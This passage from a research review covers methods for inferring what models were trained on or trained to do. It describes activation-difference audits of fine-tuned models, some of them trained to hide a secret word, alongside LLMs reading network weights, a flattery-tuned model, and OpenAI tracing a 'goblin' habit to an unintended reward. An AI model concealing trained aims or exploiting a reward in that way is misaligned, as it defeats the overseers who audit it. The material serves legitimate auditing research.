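An investigator may care less about the exact training texts than about what the model learned from them, such as a false belief or an aim it does not reveal in conversation. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares investigators with different kinds of access to 33 fine-tuned models. Some of the models had learned false facts about subjects such as baking, some had been trained on risky financial advice, and some had been trained to hide a secret word. One had been trained on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats.

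The investigator was another language model, GPT-5, which had to describe what each model had been fine-tuned to do. In one version of the test, GPT-5 could only question the fine-tuned model and the original. In the other, it also received information about how the two models' activations differed.

The researchers got this information by running the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text and averaging the difference in their activations over the first five tokens. They then found the words that the average most resembled. For the model that liked cats, these included "tiger" and "kitty". They also added the average to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate what training had changed. When they then asked the cat model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it offered a "cozy cat coffee".

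With this extra information, the investigator did more than twice as well at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The investigator could question both models with or without it, so looking inside them made a large difference.

However, each of these models had trained on one narrow subject, which seems to have affected its activations on almost any text. When the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, most of the trace disappeared, though in some cases the models also learned the intended lesson less well. Success with these models is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on a model trained on more varied data.

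Investigators who can change a model's weights can also look for hidden behaviour by training the model further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a small amount of training on a limited number of weights can bring out such behaviour, even when the investigator doesn't know what triggers it. So far this has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has compared it with other methods. *AuditBench* (2026) offers a suitable way to make that comparison, since it gives the same investigating model different tools, some for questioning a suspect model and others for reading or altering its activations.

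### Language models that read weights

Researchers have tested whether a language model can identify what another network was trained to do by reading its weights, without running experiments on it. Takehi and colleagues (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could often do this for a small network when given the weights as a long list of numbers. In November 2026, two researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the reader instead, and checked whether its correct answers came from the weights or from prior knowledge of popular training tasks.

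In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and no tools for running them. He had stopped training some of them after three steps, and Claude correctly inferred that there had been about three. These networks store running averages that start at 1, and each training step normally keeps nine-tenths of the previous value. After three steps, 0.729 (0.9³) of the starting value remains, and Claude found averages close to that figure.

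This retrodiction is sound because it combines a trace with a known rule for how the trace fades. It holds only if the programmer used the standard setting. It also works only for very short training, since after 50 steps only 0.5 per cent of the starting value would remain.

Claude was much less reliable at identifying the training data. It correctly named CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, for networks trained on it. But it gave the same answer for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food, so the answer did not distinguish between the two groups. Claude also said that one network had learned to recognise animals, when it had been trained on satellite images and classified them with over 99 per cent accuracy.

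Ahmed then reordered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network. Claude could still tell from the weights that the four vehicle outputs belonged together, but it named them from its memory of the standard order, so it gave all four the names of animals.

Kundu (2026) found a similar pattern in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, using repeated attempts and grading rules fixed in advance. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. But when Kundu gave it three language models, one trained on English, one on Japanese in Roman letters and one on Python code, it answered "English" in all 15 attempts. The five correct answers were therefore no evidence that Claude could read the language from the weights.

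In the same 15 attempts, Claude's list of likely induction heads always included the model's main one. So Claude could identify an important part of how these models worked, even though it couldn't tell what they had learned from.

Another of Kundu's tests used networks trained on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole. He added unused inputs so that the number of inputs wouldn't reveal the task. In the second version of this test, Claude was right in all 7 attempts in which it mentioned the unused inputs, and wrong in the other 21. In one of the 7, it reasoned that training never corrects the weights of an unused input, so they should still have the pattern they started with. It counted six inputs that had been used and correctly named the task. The weights of the unused inputs had survived for the same reason as the starting difference in the two-weight network, which is that nothing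 in the training data acted on them.

Claude also correctly identified which of two small language models had been fine-tuned to flatter users in all six attempts. The chance of doing this by guessing is 1 in 64. In the original study, GPT-6 Astra failed all four attempts at a similar task.

Both studies tested only one reader, on mostly small networks, and Ahmed ran most of his tests only once. Claude might do better if it could use tools to follow a signal through the whole network. But a correct guess about a famous dataset is weak evidence that the reader got the answer from the network, unless the researcher has also checked the reader's guesses about other networks of the same shape.

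### How OpenAI traced its goblins

Developers can use their own records to investigate a model's habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated its models' odd habit of using the word "goblin". ChatGPT used the word 175 per cent more often after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, and the habit grew in later models.

The first useful clue came from records of how people used ChatGPT. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. Its responses contained almost 80 times as many mentions each, on average, as other ChatGPT responses.

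OpenAI then took answers that a model had produced during training and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same problems that did not. The company had unknowingly been rewarding the habit, because the scoring system meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets checked.

This didn't explain why goblins also appeared when nobody had chosen the Nerdy personality. In training records, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread, and that it probably grew stronger when the company reused the models' answers as training data. A search of the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins.

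GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality setting, but it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor. An outsider who studied only that model could have measured the habit but would have had little reason to suspect that a discontinued setting had caused it. To trace the cause, OpenAI needed its usage records, the outputs and scores from training, and the fine-tuning data.

The explanation fits all this evidence well, but it comes from OpenAI. The most direct test would be to repeat the training with only the reward changed, and OpenAI doesn't describe doing this. It removed the reward and also filtered mentions of creatures out of the training data, so a later drop in goblin mentions wouldn't show how much each change contributed.

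### What each inference required

In every case, the investigators relied on information from outside the finished network.

| Study | What they inferred or detected | How well | What else they had to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutlu | A lasting difference between networks taught in opposite orders | Still present after 50,000 shared updates | Both networks, which had the same starting weights |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Whether a name came from the first or last stage | Over 90%, falling to about 63% after mixed training | Other names from known stages |
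| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Whether one model came from another | p-value of about 10^−8 or less in all but six of over 40 cases | The original model's training examples and their order |
| Morris and colleagues | Texts that could replace the training data | 80% accuracy, against 88% with the real data | The starting model, the training method and a collection of candidate texts |
| Huang and colleagues | The proportions of different kinds of data | Average error of 4.6 points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2 | The starting model and labelled examples from the same source |
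| *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* | What a model had been fine-tuned to do | More than twice as well as by questioning alone | The starting model |
| Ahmed | The number of training steps and the dataset | About three steps, correctly; the dataset was often wrong | The software's standard settings |
| Kundu | Whether a network was trained, and on what language | 10 of 10 untrained networks recognised; "English" every time | How untrained networks normally look |
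| OpenAI | The source of a habit | A likely cause, without a repeat of the training | Usage records, training outputs, reward scores and fine-tuning data |

Researchers repeatedly use the starting model to separate what fine-tuning changed from what was already there. When a model is trained from random weights, the starting point is much less useful for working out what to look for, and the training data are usually far larger and more varied.

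### Testing large models with unknown histories

Researchers would need a blind test on large models to find out how far these results extend. One team could train many versions of the same model, varying the proportions of data, the order of the training stages or a single added objective. Another team would receive only the finished weights and estimate the probability of each possible training history. The first team could then reveal the starting model, some candidate training texts and finally the order of the data, measuring how much each improved the estimates.

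Some models should have histories missing from the second team's list, so that the organisers can count how often the investigators correctly say that none of the options fits. The organisers should also include networks with scrambled weights. If an investigator gives the same answer for those as for the intact ones, the answer didn't come from the weights.

The training would need to resemble what companies do, with varied data, weight decay and several rounds of fine-tuning. The organisers could also keep training some of the models on the same new data and repeat the test at intervals to see how quickly each trace fades.

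Researchers wouldn't have to train every model from the beginning, because they could start from a published checkpoint. A small set of suitable models already exists. For both the 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo 2, the developers ran the last part of training three times on the same 50 billion tokens, each time in a different order. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried to identify which of the three resulting models had generated a passage of 640 tokens. For the larger models, the median p-value was about 0.001, but for a quarter of the passages it was 0.06 or more.

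For the largest commercial models, only the developers have the records needed to check what researchers infer about training from the network. An independent body could hold those records until outside researchers had submitted their conclusions, and then publish both.
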